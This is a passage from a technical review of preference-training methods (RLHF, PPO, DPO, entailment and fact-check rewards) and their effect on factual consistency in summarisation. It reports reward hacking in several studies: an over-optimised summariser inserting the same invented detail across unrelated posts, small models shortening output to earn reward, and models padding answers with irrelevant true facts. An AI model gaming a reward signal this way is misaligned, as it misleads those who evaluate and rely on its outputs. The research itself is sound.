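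The finished dataset contained 64,832 comparisons. The summaries came from Reddit users, SFT models and earlier versions of the preference-trained model. Most pairs received a single label. When two labellers judged the same pair, they agreed 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On one subset, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, so carelessness does not seem to be the main reason for the disagreement.

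### What the reward model learned

Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters and tested whether their scores reflected factual accuracy. In one test, they reversed the roles of the people in good summaries, which creates an intrinsic hallucination. The larger model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. In another, labellers made small edits to improve existing summaries. The larger model scored the edited version higher in 82.8% of cases, and other people preferred it in 84.1%.

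It still made factual mistakes. Correcting "she loved me" to "she liked me" in one summary raised the score by 0.82. But in a summary about a friend who smashed the writer's phone, correcting "I lost a good friend" to "I lost a good phone" lowered the score by 0.64.

The reward model was also biased towards longer summaries. When an improving edit made the summary shorter, the larger model scored the edit higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. This bias matters for accuracy because the simplest way to correct an extrinsic hallucination is to delete it, which shortens the summary.

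### Win rates and accuracy ratings

The researchers then trained summarisers of both sizes with PPO, which took about 320 GPU-days for the larger one. Labellers compared the results with the summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, and preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summary 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times as large. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did better than either. Its summaries were longer than the users' own, and correcting for length lowered its win rate by about five points, to roughly 65%.

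Labellers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Any unsupported or contradicted statement, however small, limited the accuracy score to 5, and a substantial one lowered it to 4.

The preference-trained models scored higher than the SFT models on all four scales, including accuracy. Coverage improved most. The larger model received a perfect overall score for 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the SFT model of the same size and 23% for the users' own summaries. These ratings are the best evidence that training on general preferences can make summaries more accurate, because trained labellers compared the summaries with the posts using a clear definition of an error. But the labellers came from the same pool whose preferences had trained the model, so the ratings aren't an independent check.

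Across the models, overall quality closely followed coverage. In one published example, an 18-year-old asks how to read his relationship with a girl who had turned away from his kiss. His own summary, which calls their feelings "obviously mutual", scored 4 for accuracy, 7 for coverage and 6 overall. The post's title, used as a summary, scored 7 for accuracy, 2 for coverage and 2 overall. These ratings are sensible, because the title is a useless summary, but training a model to maximise the overall score rewards covering the whole story more than avoiding an unsupported detail.

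### Optimising the reward too hard

A reward model only approximates the labellers' judgement, and PPO optimises for summaries that the model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. To test the effect of stronger optimisation, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarisers against an earlier reward model, with progressively weaker penalties for moving away from the SFT model. Labellers liked the summaries more after light optimisation. With further optimisation, the predicted preference kept rising while the actual preference fell, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

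The most extreme summariser had a KL divergence of about 250 from the SFT model, compared with 14 for the final 6.7-billion-parameter model. Its summary of a post by a man who wanted to take up gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". The phrase "despite tried reasonable compromise offer" appeared in its summaries of a problem at work, a dispute over a roommate's rent and a landlord's failure to repair a fridge. All three posts are very unlikely to have mentioned such an offer, so the summariser had apparently learned to add a made-up detail that the reward model scored highly, whatever the post was about.

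Training of the final models stopped well short of this point. Collecting more labels can move the point further out, but the labels become less reliable as the summaries improve. Two labellers agreed on 71% of pairs of summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter SFT model, but on only about 60% of pairs from its preference-trained successor.

### DPO on the same comparisons

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues used OpenAI's comparisons to test DPO against PPO. Both methods started from the same SFT version of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries won about 61% of comparisons with the Reddit users' own, and PPO's won 57%. The DPO figure matches the win rate of OpenAI's smaller model only by coincidence, since the judges were different.

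In direct comparisons, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. DPO was also less sensitive to the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. At high temperatures, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the original GPT-J.

These results show that DPO is a good way to learn from the comparisons, but they are little evidence of factual accuracy. GPT-4 was asked which summary better conveyed the important information and was more concise. It might well reject a summary with an obvious error on those grounds, but it did not have to check every statement.

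### Errors that overall ratings miss

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, examined what influences people's overall ratings of a text. They collected 900 texts by four language models and by human writers, which summarised news articles, described products or answered how-to questions. One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten types of error. Another group rated its overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then fitted a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall rating.

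Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. "Inconsistency" (misrepresenting the material in the request) and "factuality" errors (false claims about the world) lowered it much less. For a summary, inconsistency is almost the same as a lack of factual consistency.

The effects may be small because people notice such errors but do not mind them much, or because they fail to notice them. A second experiment by Hosking and colleagues suggests that people fail to notice them. They instructed models to answer in a cautious or an assertive tone, then had crowdworkers, who were not shown the instruction, check the answers for errors. The researchers checked a subset themselves. The table excludes answers in which the model refused the request.

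| Tone | Inconsistent: crowdworkers | Inconsistent: researchers | Factually wrong: crowdworkers | Factually wrong: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8.5% | 14.6% | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 5.0% | 15.2% | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.6% | 19.3% | 2.2% | 24.6% |

In answers written with no instruction about tone, the crowdworkers reported inconsistencies at a third of the researchers' rate, although their only task was to find errors. People who only give an overall rating probably notice even fewer. The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' figures are rough, because they checked only 300 answers for each type of error, or about 60 for each version of the instructions. They also knew what they were testing. Even so, the gap for assertive answers is too large to be due to sampling error.

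If people overlook errors in confident text, preference training can reward a model for sounding more certain. In these ratings, assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. Llama 2 13B, a chat model that Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence, since the two models differ in many other ways.

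The crowdworkers' opinion of a text also affected how they judged its accuracy. When shown an answer to a different question, they marked it as less factual, even though the researchers had told them to judge facts independently of the question. A similar halo effect could have raised the accuracy ratings in OpenAI's experiment if labellers were less critical of summaries they already liked. But OpenAI's labellers had much more training than the crowdworkers, so the effect may have been smaller.

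### Factual consistency after training on human preferences

Two later groups measured how training on human preferences between Reddit summaries affected models' factual consistency. Both were developing methods that need no human labels, and used the preference-trained models as baselines. The table gives the average AlignScore, out of 100.

| Model | Method | Before | After | Change | Measured by |
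|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | DPO | 89.2 | 88.1 | −1.1 | Choi and colleagues |
| GPT-J (6B) | PPO | 89.2 | 83.1 | −6.1 | Choi and colleagues |
| GPT-J (6B) | PPO | 89.6 | 81.5 | −8.1 | Ye and colleagues |
| BART (0.4B) | PPO | 84.9 | 73.1 | −11.8 | Ye and colleagues |
| LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | PPO | 91.4 | 90.2 | −1.2 | Ye and colleagues |

AlignScore fell in all five rows, but the rows are not five independent results, because Choi and colleagues and Ye and colleagues tested the same publicly available PPO version of GPT-J. Both groups also scored the model with FactCC, and their results conflict. After PPO, the FactCC score fell from 64.2 to 54.4 in Choi and colleagues' tests but rose from 30.9 to 34.1 in Ye and colleagues'. The FactCC results therefore neither confirm nor refute the decline in AlignScore.

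BART's large loss may reflect unsuccessful training more than a preference for inaccurate summaries. Its scores also fell on FactCC, ROUGE-L and on BARTScore, which Ye and colleagues used to check coherence. LLaMA-3.2 started from Meta's released model, which had already been through RLHF, so its small decline measures only the effect of further RLHF.

The decline after DPO is too small to attribute to human preferences. When Choi and colleagues continued supervised training of the SFT model on Reddit users' summaries, its AlignScore fell to 87.3, lower than after DPO. PPO's decline is harder to dismiss, and it was slightly larger, from 83.5 to 75.9, with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. These results don't show that DPO generally produces more faithful summaries than PPO, because different teams trained the two models with different settings.

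These measurements conflict with OpenAI's ratings, in which preference training improved accuracy. The models differ, and the open versions may be worse. OpenAI's labellers may also have missed errors, while AlignScore can penalise correct statements. Human annotators could settle the question by checking the PPO models' statements one by one, but both groups relied on automatic metrics for those models. On the present evidence, training on overall preferences does not reliably improve factual consistency, and with PPO it may well reduce it.

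### Improving the human labels

The problem might lie in how people gave their preferences rather than in using human preferences at all. Hosking and colleagues suggest recruiting a stable pool of trained and motivated annotators, or combining several people's judgements. They also think that precise instructions and many examples would help annotators distinguish types of error.

OpenAI had already followed much of this advice by giving its labellers training, detailed instructions and regular feedback. Yet the open GPT-J model trained with PPO on their comparisons still had a lower AlignScore than its SFT version. Better annotators are probably not enough if they are still asked "which summary is better?".

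Asking people to look for specific errors seems to make them take more account of those errors in their overall ratings. In their first experiment, Hosking and colleagues also collected overall ratings from the crowdworkers who had checked for errors. For almost every type of error, these ratings correlated more strongly with the errors than did the ratings of people who had not seen the checklist.

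OpenAI's labellers also penalised unsupported statements when they rated news summaries on the four scales. They often preferred an article's first three sentences to its official summary, which surprised the researchers. In 20 of the 143 cases that the researchers examined, the two ratings differed by at least three points. Ten of those 20 official summaries contained information not in the article.

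Another option is to select the comparisons on which people agree. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) trained four 13-billion-parameter reward models, each on a different sample of 2,000 of OpenAI's comparisons. One sample contained pairs with high agreement, one contained pairs with low agreement, one had an even spread of agreement levels, and one was random. They then compared each model's scores with expert ratings of news summaries, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two orderings match and about 0 when they are unrelated.

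The best version of the high-agreement model scored 0.75 for agreement with the experts on factual consistency, compared with 0.29 for the low-agreement model and 0.35 for the even-spread model. Yet the even-spread model was best at predicting which summary people would prefer in new comparisons, and it agreed most closely with the experts on relevance, at 0.74. How well a reward model predicts preferences in new comparisons is therefore a poor guide to whether it will make a summariser more faithful.

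The case for selecting high-agreement pairs is weaker than these figures suggest, because randomly selected pairs reached 0.69. Gooding and Mansoor used ROUGE to evaluate the summarisers trained with their reward models, and ROUGE cannot measure whether the summaries became more faithful.

Separate accuracy labels would address the problem most directly, but training would still need to reward coverage as well, and the labels would be expensive. OpenAI's comparisons took labellers thousands of hours, and checking every statement in a summary against the post takes longer than choosing a preferred summary.

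## Automatic fact checks as the training signal

Automatic checks can label text for accuracy much more cheaply than people can. In 2023 one group used an entailment model's score as the reward in reinforcement learning, and another used claim-level verification to build preference pairs for DPO. In both cases human checkers confirmed that the text became more accurate, though some results were weaker than the automatic scores indicated. Most later work concerns text that a model writes from memory, with no source document, so it is less directly relevant to summarisation.

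### An entailment score as the reward

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, took summarisers that had already been through SFT and trained them further without any human preferences. The reward is the logarithm of $p_E(x,y)$, the probability, according to an entailment model with 11 billion parameters, that the source entails the summary. As in RLHF, a penalty keeps the policy close to the SFT model. Added up over a whole summary, the two parts are

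$$R(x,y) = (1-\alpha)\log p_E(x,y) - \alpha \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Roit and colleagues tried a weak penalty ($\alpha = 0.1$) and a stronger one ($\alpha = 0.2$). The formula for the optimal policy in the DPO derivation implies that, under this reward, the ideal policy multiplies the SFT model's probability for each summary by $p_E$ raised to the power $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, which is 9 for the weak penalty and 4 for the stronger one. The probability of a summary with $p_E = 0.5$ would therefore fall by a factor of 512 under the weak penalty, or 16 under the stronger one, relative to that of a summary the source certainly entails.

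The main experiment used T5 models and XSum, the BBC collection whose reference summaries often contain unsupported details. For 100 test articles, three raters per summary answered yes-or-no questions and were told to answer "no" for any slight deviation. The table gives results for the largest model, with 11 billion parameters.

| Summaries | Entailed, by the reward model (%) | Supported, by raters (%) | Salient (%) | Concise (%) | Length (tokens) |
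|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 63.9 | 27.3 | 61.6 | 35.0 | 21.7 |
| SFT on filtered references | 74.5 | 31.3 | 61.3 | 34.3 | 20.7 |
| Entailment reward, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 83.2 | 39.0 | 70.6 | 45.3 | 20.1 |
| Entailment reward, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 94.7 | 56.6 | 78.0 | 61.0 | 17.7 |
| BBC reference summaries | – | 23.6 | 62.6 | 30.3 | – |

The weak penalty doubled the share of summaries that raters considered fully supported. Filtering was much less effective. It used the same entailment model to discard the roughly 40% of training examples whose reference summaries it classified as unsupported, and the resulting gain of four points is within the margin of error. Removing bad training examples therefore does not appear to work as well as penalising the summarisation model's own errors.

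The raters' figure of 56.6% is far below the reward model's 94.7%. A majority of raters still judged 39 of the best model's 100 summaries unsupported, and in 28 of those the problem was a local addition, usually a name, number, place or job title. One article mentioned Kevin O'Malley without giving his position, and the summary called him the Irish ambassador. The reward model had passed most of these additions. Roit and colleagues suspect that it relied on facts from its own training instead of evidence in the article. If so, reinforcement learning against this reward cannot remove such additions, because hallucinations that the reward model accepts are not penalised.

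The more accurate summaries were somewhat less detailed. They became 18% shorter, and ROUGE-1 fell from 45.3 to 41.8, though agreement with these references is a poor target. In a separate analysis of the strong-penalty model, Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which a summary's entailment verdict changed during training. The summary dropped a detail in 27 of them, changed its main claim in 16, and replaced something specific with a broader description in 13. For example, astronauts who had "landed in Florida" were later said to have "returned to Earth".

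The summaries showed little sign of wholesale copying. The share of their words that also appear in the article rose from 69% to 75%, but a measure of the length of copied passages only rose from 0.79 to 0.98. The raters didn't seem to miss the lost details, and scored the shorter summaries as more salient. This result may not hold for longer documents. XSum summaries are one sentence long and cover news, whereas a detail left out of a hospital summary could be a drug dose that the reader needs.

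Small models did less well. The 220-million-parameter model, trained with the same settings as the larger ones, learned to earn the reward by writing summaries about half as long as the references. The 770-million-parameter model's summaries stayed close to their original length.

Roit and colleagues also trained a model on TL;DR and compared its summaries with those OpenAI had published from its 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on human comparisons. The reward model classified as entailed 99.4% of the summaries from their entailment-trained model, 94.6% of OpenAI's and 94.1% of those from their own SFT model. A question-answering metric not used in training also ranked the entailment-trained model first, by about three points. The comparison reveals little about how human preferences changed OpenAI's model, because it lacks OpenAI's own SFT model as a baseline. It does suggest that training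 with a check aimed at accuracy can make summaries of Reddit posts more accurate than training with a general preference reward had.

### Preference pairs from checked claims

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, replaced reinforcement learning with DPO. Their models wrote short biographies of well-known people and answered questions about medical conditions. Neither task has a source document, so the model answers a prompt such as "Write a short biography of Mary Wollstonecraft" from what it learned in training. The experiment therefore measures truth about the world, judged against Wikipedia, rather than factual consistency with a source.

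The pairs come from the model's own answers, which a program scores for truthfulness. GPT-3.5 first splits each answer into atomic claims. One scoring method follows FActScore. A small Llama model, fine-tuned for fact-checking, tests whether the relevant Wikipedia article supports each claim, and the answer's score is the share of claims that are supported.

The alternative uses no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns each claim in a response into a question, so that "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" becomes "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?". A Llama model then answers the question 20 times, and a program groups matching answers. The share of answers in the largest group counts as the model's confidence, and the average over all claims is the response's score. This relies on the finding that language models tend to be right when they answer consistently. However, the method as described never checks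 that the largest group agrees with the claim. A response that said Yo-Yo Ma plays the flute could get the maximum score for that claim if the model answered "cello" all 20 times.

For each prompt, Tian and colleagues compared every pair of answers, labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred, and dropped ties. Ten answers give 45 pairs, so the 296 people in the biography training set yielded up to 13,320 pairs. The 900 medical questions, with six answers each, yielded up to 13,500. No human labelled these pairs. By comparison, professional fact-checkers take about nine minutes to check one biography.

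The table shows the average number of correct and incorrect facts per answer for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, as counted by FActScore.

| Training | Biographies: correct | Biographies: incorrect | Medical: correct | Medical: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| DPO, scored against Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| DPO, scored by confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |
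| Meta's chat version (RLHF) | 19.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 5.5 |

Counting both correct and incorrect facts shows when a model becomes more accurate by saying less. Scoring against Wikipedia removed more than half of the errors in the biographies and almost half of those in the medical answers, and it also increased the number of correct facts. Confidence scoring usually removed errors, along with a few correct facts, but with the older Llama 1 it increased the incorrect facts in medical answers from 6.3 to 6.9.

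Because FActScore was used both to label the training data and to measure the results, Tian and colleagues paid people to check a sample of the Llama 1 answers against Wikipedia. The human-rated accuracy of biographies rose from 58% to 85%, a gain of about 26 points, and the gain measured by FActScore was nearly the same. For medical answers, the gain was 18 points by human rating and 27 by FActScore. The human ratings confirmed the improvement on both tasks, but FActScore overstated the medical gain by half. The trained models also wrote simpler sentences, and some biographies presented accurate facts out of chronological order.

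Scoring against Wikipedia is easy to adapt to summaries, since the source document can replace Wikipedia. Confidence scoring is harder to adapt because the model answers questions without the source. Its confidence cannot indicate which drug a particular patient takes, and if the source contradicts common knowledge, its confidence will be higher for the common view.

### Learning only from the right sentences

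A preferred summary can contain errors, and a rejected one usually contains a lot of accurate information. Suppose the preferred summary has four correct sentences and one false one, and the rejected summary has two correct and three false. DPO raises the probability of the false sentence in the preferred summary and lowers that of the two correct sentences in the rejected one.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, remove these sentences from the loss. An annotation model marks every sentence $s_i$ of a text with $a_i = 0$ if it is correct and $a_i = 1$ if it contains a hallucination. The log-ratio of a text is the sum of the log-ratios of its sentences,

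$$h_\theta(s_i) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})},$$

so leaving out a sentence only means dropping a term. The new loss keeps the correct sentences of the preferred text and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one:

$$L_{\text{Mask}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_{i:\,a_i^w = 0} h_\theta(s_i^w) \;-\; \beta \sum_{j:\,a_j^l = 1} h_\theta(s_j^l)\Big).$$

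In the example, training raises the probability of four sentences and lowers that of three. The other three have no direct effect on training, but they stay in the context, so the model still learns to write a correct sentence after a false one.

The mask also affects sentences that appear in both texts. In DPO, the log-ratios of a shared sentence cancel if the text before it is the same. With the mask, a correct shared sentence is counted only on the preferred side, so training makes it more likely, while a false one becomes less likely. This is better for accuracy than letting the log-ratios cancel.

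Gu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 8,000 knowledge questions, again with no source document. On 177 questions about unfamiliar topics, the share of correct sentences rose from 49.2% to 68.4% with ordinary DPO and to 77.5% with Mask-DPO. The annotation model that judged these answers had also labelled the training pairs. On FActScore, which was not used for labelling, the original model scored 19.4%, DPO 23.4% and Mask-DPO 25.6%. The order is the same, but the advantage of Mask-DPO over DPO is about two points instead of nine.

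On biographies, a task outside the training data, the masked model's FActScore rose from 30.3% to 39.4%. It improved by writing less, with incorrect facts falling from 31.6 to 15.2 per biography and correct ones from 16.8 to 12.2. A version of Tian and colleagues' method, applied to the same model, reached 38.0% and kept 15.9 correct facts per biography, a result many readers would prefer.

The mask is more useful for longer summaries. It can help a lot with a hospital summary of 20 sentences, but an XSum summary is only one sentence, so a single unsupported name would remove the entire preferred text from the loss. Finer masks are possible, and SALT, a loss used for clinical text, works on tokens.

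### Correcting labels and adding a margin

General preference datasets have a different problem, which is that the preferred text is sometimes the less accurate one. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, propose a variant called F-DPO that needs only one extra label per text: $h = 0$ if it is factual and $h = 1$ if it contains a hallucination. (This $h$ is a label and has nothing to do with the log-ratio $h_\theta$.) The difference within a pair is

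$$\Delta h = h_l - h_w.$$

If $\Delta h = -1$, the preferred text is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, so F-DPO swaps them. Four of the seven OpenAI labellers who judged summaries of the Reddit post about wedding dresses chose the inaccurate one, and this rule would reverse their choice. It would also reverse a preference for a detailed summary with one small error over an accurate summary with almost no information, because a yes-or-no label doesn't record how serious an error is or how much a summary covers.

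After the swaps, $\Delta h$ is 1 when only the rejected text is hallucinated and 0 when the two texts have the same label. F-DPO then subtracts a margin $\lambda$ from the gap between the log-ratios:

$$L_{\text{F-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l) - \lambda\,\Delta h\big]\Big).$$

Pairs with equal labels keep the ordinary DPO loss. When the labels differ, the model has to separate the two texts by an extra $\lambda$ before the loss becomes small. The recommended value is 100. In the earlier worked example, with $\beta = 0.1$ and a gap of 5 between the log-ratios, DPO gave the pair a weight of 0.38. With $\lambda = 100$ the weight is above 0.999, and it falls to a half only when the gap reaches 100. The model therefore keeps learning from factual differences at nearly full strength long after DPO would have reduced their weight.

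The 45,000 training pairs came from a public collection of general chat preferences and from answers into which a language model had inserted two or three plausible errors. In 20,000 of them, only the rejected text was hallucinated. Across seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate in five. F-DPO lowered it in all but Gemma 2 2B, where it rose from 9.8% to 11.6%.

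Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate fell the most, from 0.424 to 0.084, compared with 0.302 for ordinary DPO. Swapping labels without the margin lowered the rate only to 0.280, while using the margin without swapping lowered it to 0.150. The margin may work without swapping partly because, if the formula applies unchanged, it becomes a bonus of 100 for misordered pairs. Their loss is then close to zero from the start, so they have almost no effect on training.

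GPT-4o-mini judged these results and had also labelled the training data. It scored each answer from 0 to 10, and a score below 5 counted as a hallucination. Its scores correlated well with human ratings on a sample (0.8), but the published examples show that they reflected more than factual accuracy. An answer that went along with a request to defeat an agency's encryption got 1 for factuality because it promoted illegal acts, while a refusal got 9. Some of the measured fall in hallucination may therefore reflect more refusals.

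The result also depends heavily on the test set. On AlpacaEval, a standard set of 805 instructions, the original Qwen3-8B had a hallucination rate of only 0.017, and F-DPO raised it to 0.030. The difference is about ten answers, which is weak evidence of harm, but F-DPO clearly did not produce the fivefold reduction on this test set.

### Whose text the model learns from

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that training a model to prefer more accurate texts can make it less accurate, depending on how those texts were produced. Llama 2 7B wrote biographies with a FActScore of 39.1 unaided and 55.4 with retrieved documents in its prompt. The researchers then used DPO to train the model to write without documents, with the document-aided biographies as preferred texts and the unaided ones as rejected texts. Its score fell to 23.5, with 34.9 errors per biography. When both texts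 in each pair were the model's own unaided work, and the researchers used FActScore to choose between them, the score rose to 41.6, with 20.7 errors per biography.

The likely explanation is that the better biographies contained facts the model did not know. It could not learn thousands of new facts from the pairs, but it could learn to write as if it knew them, and it guessed the details. Gu and colleagues saw the same effect in Llama 3.1 8B. Training on pairs whose preferred texts were generated with a reference document in the prompt lowered its score from 49.2% to 39.4%. Pairs written entirely by another model, InternLM2, raised it to 59.4%, compared with 77.5% for pairs made from the model's own texts.

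A summariser is less exposed to this danger because the source is in its prompt during both training and use. A detailed preferred summary does no harm if every detail is in the source. The danger returns when the writer of the preferred text had information from outside the source, as the BBC's journalists did. *On-policy pairs*, in which the model being trained writes both texts, avoid the danger as long as the checker catches unsupported additions.

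Lin and colleagues also tested how accuracy and helpfulness interact. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on two sets of preference pairs, one labelled for how well an answer followed the instruction and the other for the share of its claims that were correct.

| DPO training pairs (after ordinary SFT) | Win rate (%) | Biographies: correct facts | Biographies: incorrect facts |
|---|---|---|---|
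| None | 27.1 | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| Instruction-following | 50.0 | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| Factual | 40.8 | 19.8 | 23.9 |
| Both | 51.7 | 23.7 | 30.3 |

Win rates compare each model with the one trained on instruction-following pairs. Training on those pairs made answers longer and added eight errors per biography. Adding the factual pairs removed more than half of those extra errors without reducing helpfulness, but the combined model still made more errors than the SFT model it started from. The full FLAME recipe, which also changes the SFT stage so that the model learns factual answers from its own texts, produced 25.9 correct and 28.5 incorrect facts.

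### Fixed pairs and online rewards

DPO normally learns *offline*, from a fixed set of pairs. As the model changes, the pairs contain fewer of the mistakes it now makes. *Online* reinforcement learning, such as PPO, scores new texts throughout training. Roit and colleagues did this in 2023, using a fast entailment model for the scoring. Claim-level verification was too slow for online training until recently. For example, VeriScore, a metric similar to FActScore that looks up evidence with Google Search, took about two minutes per answer.

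Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, cut that to under five seconds by checking claims in parallel. Their algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several answers to a question and compares the reward of each with the group's average. Answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely, so GRPO does not need PPO's value function. For an answer with $T$ claims, of which $F$ are supported, the reward is

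$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[y \succ y_{\text{ref}}].$$

The three terms reward precision, detail and relevance. The relevance term equals $\mu$ if a language model rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to reason before answering and tested it on six sets of factual questions. Win rates compare each version with the original model.

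| Training | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| DPO, pairs chosen for precision | 67.8 | 25.7 | 37.8 |
| GRPO, precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| GRPO, precision and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| GRPO, precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |

DPO was almost exactly as precise as the researchers' main GRPO model (the last row), but its win rate was much lower, at 37.8% compared with 54.4%. Most of that gap comes from the reward rather than from online training. With precision as the only goal, GRPO won 43.5% of comparisons, about six points more than DPO. Adding a relevance term to the reward raised the win rate by another eleven points. DPO pairs chosen for relevance as well as precision might have closed much of the gap, but the experiment did not include them.

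The version with the best precision and the most supported claims had the lowest win rate. It padded its answers with true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early run, a model asked who Leon Wildes is replied that he is an immigration attorney, then listed correct facts about immigration law. Checking a summary against its source limits such digressions, but a summariser could still fill the summary with safe, trivial details.

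Online training also took more computing power, using 40 H100 processors for the model and another 32 for fact-checking. The DPO run used 16, plus a single round of fact-checking beforehand. The researchers evaluated the models with the original VeriScore and a stronger judge than the one in the reward, but no humans checked the answers.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward with no partial credit: an answer gets 1 if a language model finds no contradiction between it and retrieved web pages, and 0 if it finds any. According to the paper's introduction, training with this reward cut the share of incorrect claims in long answers by Qwen3-8B from 76.2% to 45.8%, compared with 66.9% for DPO and 51.7% for GRPO with VeriScore as the reward. The results section gives a lower starting rate, 61.9%. The model's score on AlpacaEval fell by 1.4%,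 compared with 22.8% with the VeriScore reward. The researchers argue that a yes-or-no reward is harder to game because a change of style cannot earn a slightly higher score.

Under all-or-nothing scoring, longer answers are less likely to be rewarded. If each claim has a 95% chance of being correct, independently of the others, an answer with five claims is free of errors 77% of the time and one with 20 claims only 36% of the time. This gives the model a strong incentive to write less, although the KL penalty counteracts it and the trained model kept nearly all of its correct claims. When every answer in a group contains an error, all the rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing from that question under GRPO. The reward therefore suits short summaries better than long essays, but its definition of an error is too narrow for summarisation because it covers only contradictions. In the invented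 hospital note, it would penalise the false heart attack but not the made-up appointment with a cardiologist.

Both rewards are now standard points of comparison, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses them as its two reinforcement-learning baselines. Other work makes the feedback more detailed. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) uses a language model to check whether the evidence entails each sentence of the reasoning, and adds the result to a reward for the correct final answer.

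Neither precision nor an absence of contradictions says anything about what an answer leaves out. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, found that rewards based on FActScore consistently gained precision at the expense of recall. They add a checklist for each question. The untrained model answers the question eight times, and the claims that Wikipedia supports go on the list, minus duplicates and trivia. During training, an answer's recall reward is the share of the checklist that it states correctly:

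$$R_{\text{recall}} = \frac{N_{\text{consistent}}}{N_{\text{consistent}} + N_{\text{contradictory}} + N_{\text{missing}}}.$$

Such a list can never be complete for open questions, and it contains only what the model already knew. Summaries are easier because everything they could properly include is in the source. A checklist drawn from the source could reward coverage directly, but a person or model would first have to decide which facts are worth keeping.

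## Pairs drawn from a model's own decoding

A language model can write accurate and inaccurate summaries of the same source, depending on the decoding procedure used to pick words from its probabilities. Two research groups used this to make preference pairs without human labels or reference summaries. One always labelled the summary from the more reliable procedure as preferred, and its gains were modest. The other used two automatic metrics to choose the preferred summary, and its gains were larger, at least for older models. The groups' results seem to conflict on whether the two summaries in a pair should be similar. A side effect of DPO that makes good summaries less likely may partly explain this.

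### Greedy decoding, beam search and sampling

At each step, a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. A *decoding strategy* is a rule for turning those probabilities into text.

*Greedy decoding* always takes the most likely next token. This can produce a text that is not very likely as a whole. Suppose a summary of the invented hospital note has reached "The man had", and the model gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and "acid" 0.4. The most likely continuation after "a" is "heart attack", at 0.4, and after "acid" it is "reflux", at 0.95. Greedy decoding produces "a heart attack", which has a total probability of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, even though "acid reflux" has a higher one, 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38.

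*Beam search* avoids this mistake by keeping several unfinished texts at once. With a beam size of $k$, it extends each of the $k$ most likely beginnings with every possible token, then keeps the $k$ most likely results. A beam size of 2 is enough to find "acid reflux" in the example. Beam search does not check the text against the source, so it favours the accurate diagnosis only if the model assigns it a higher probability.

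*Sampling* draws each token at random according to its probability. A setting called the temperature, $\tau$, changes the odds:

$$p_\tau(v) = \frac{p(v)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_u p(u)^{1/\tau}}.$$

At $\tau = 1$ the probabilities are unchanged, and lower values bring sampling closer to greedy decoding. At $\tau = 5$, a token that was 100,000 times less likely than the most likely one becomes only 10 times less likely. Since a vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, the sampled text is mostly gibberish.

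Ye and colleagues measured how much the strategy matters for models without prior preference training for accuracy. The table shows the average AlignScore.

| Model and dataset | Best beam summary | Second-best beam summary | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, XSum | 61.9 | 61.5 | 58.9 | 19.2 |
| GPT-J, TL;DR | 89.6 | 89.0 | 83.6 | 60.3 |
| LLaMA-3.2 (3B), XSum | 86.1 | 85.3 | 83.6 | 67.3 |
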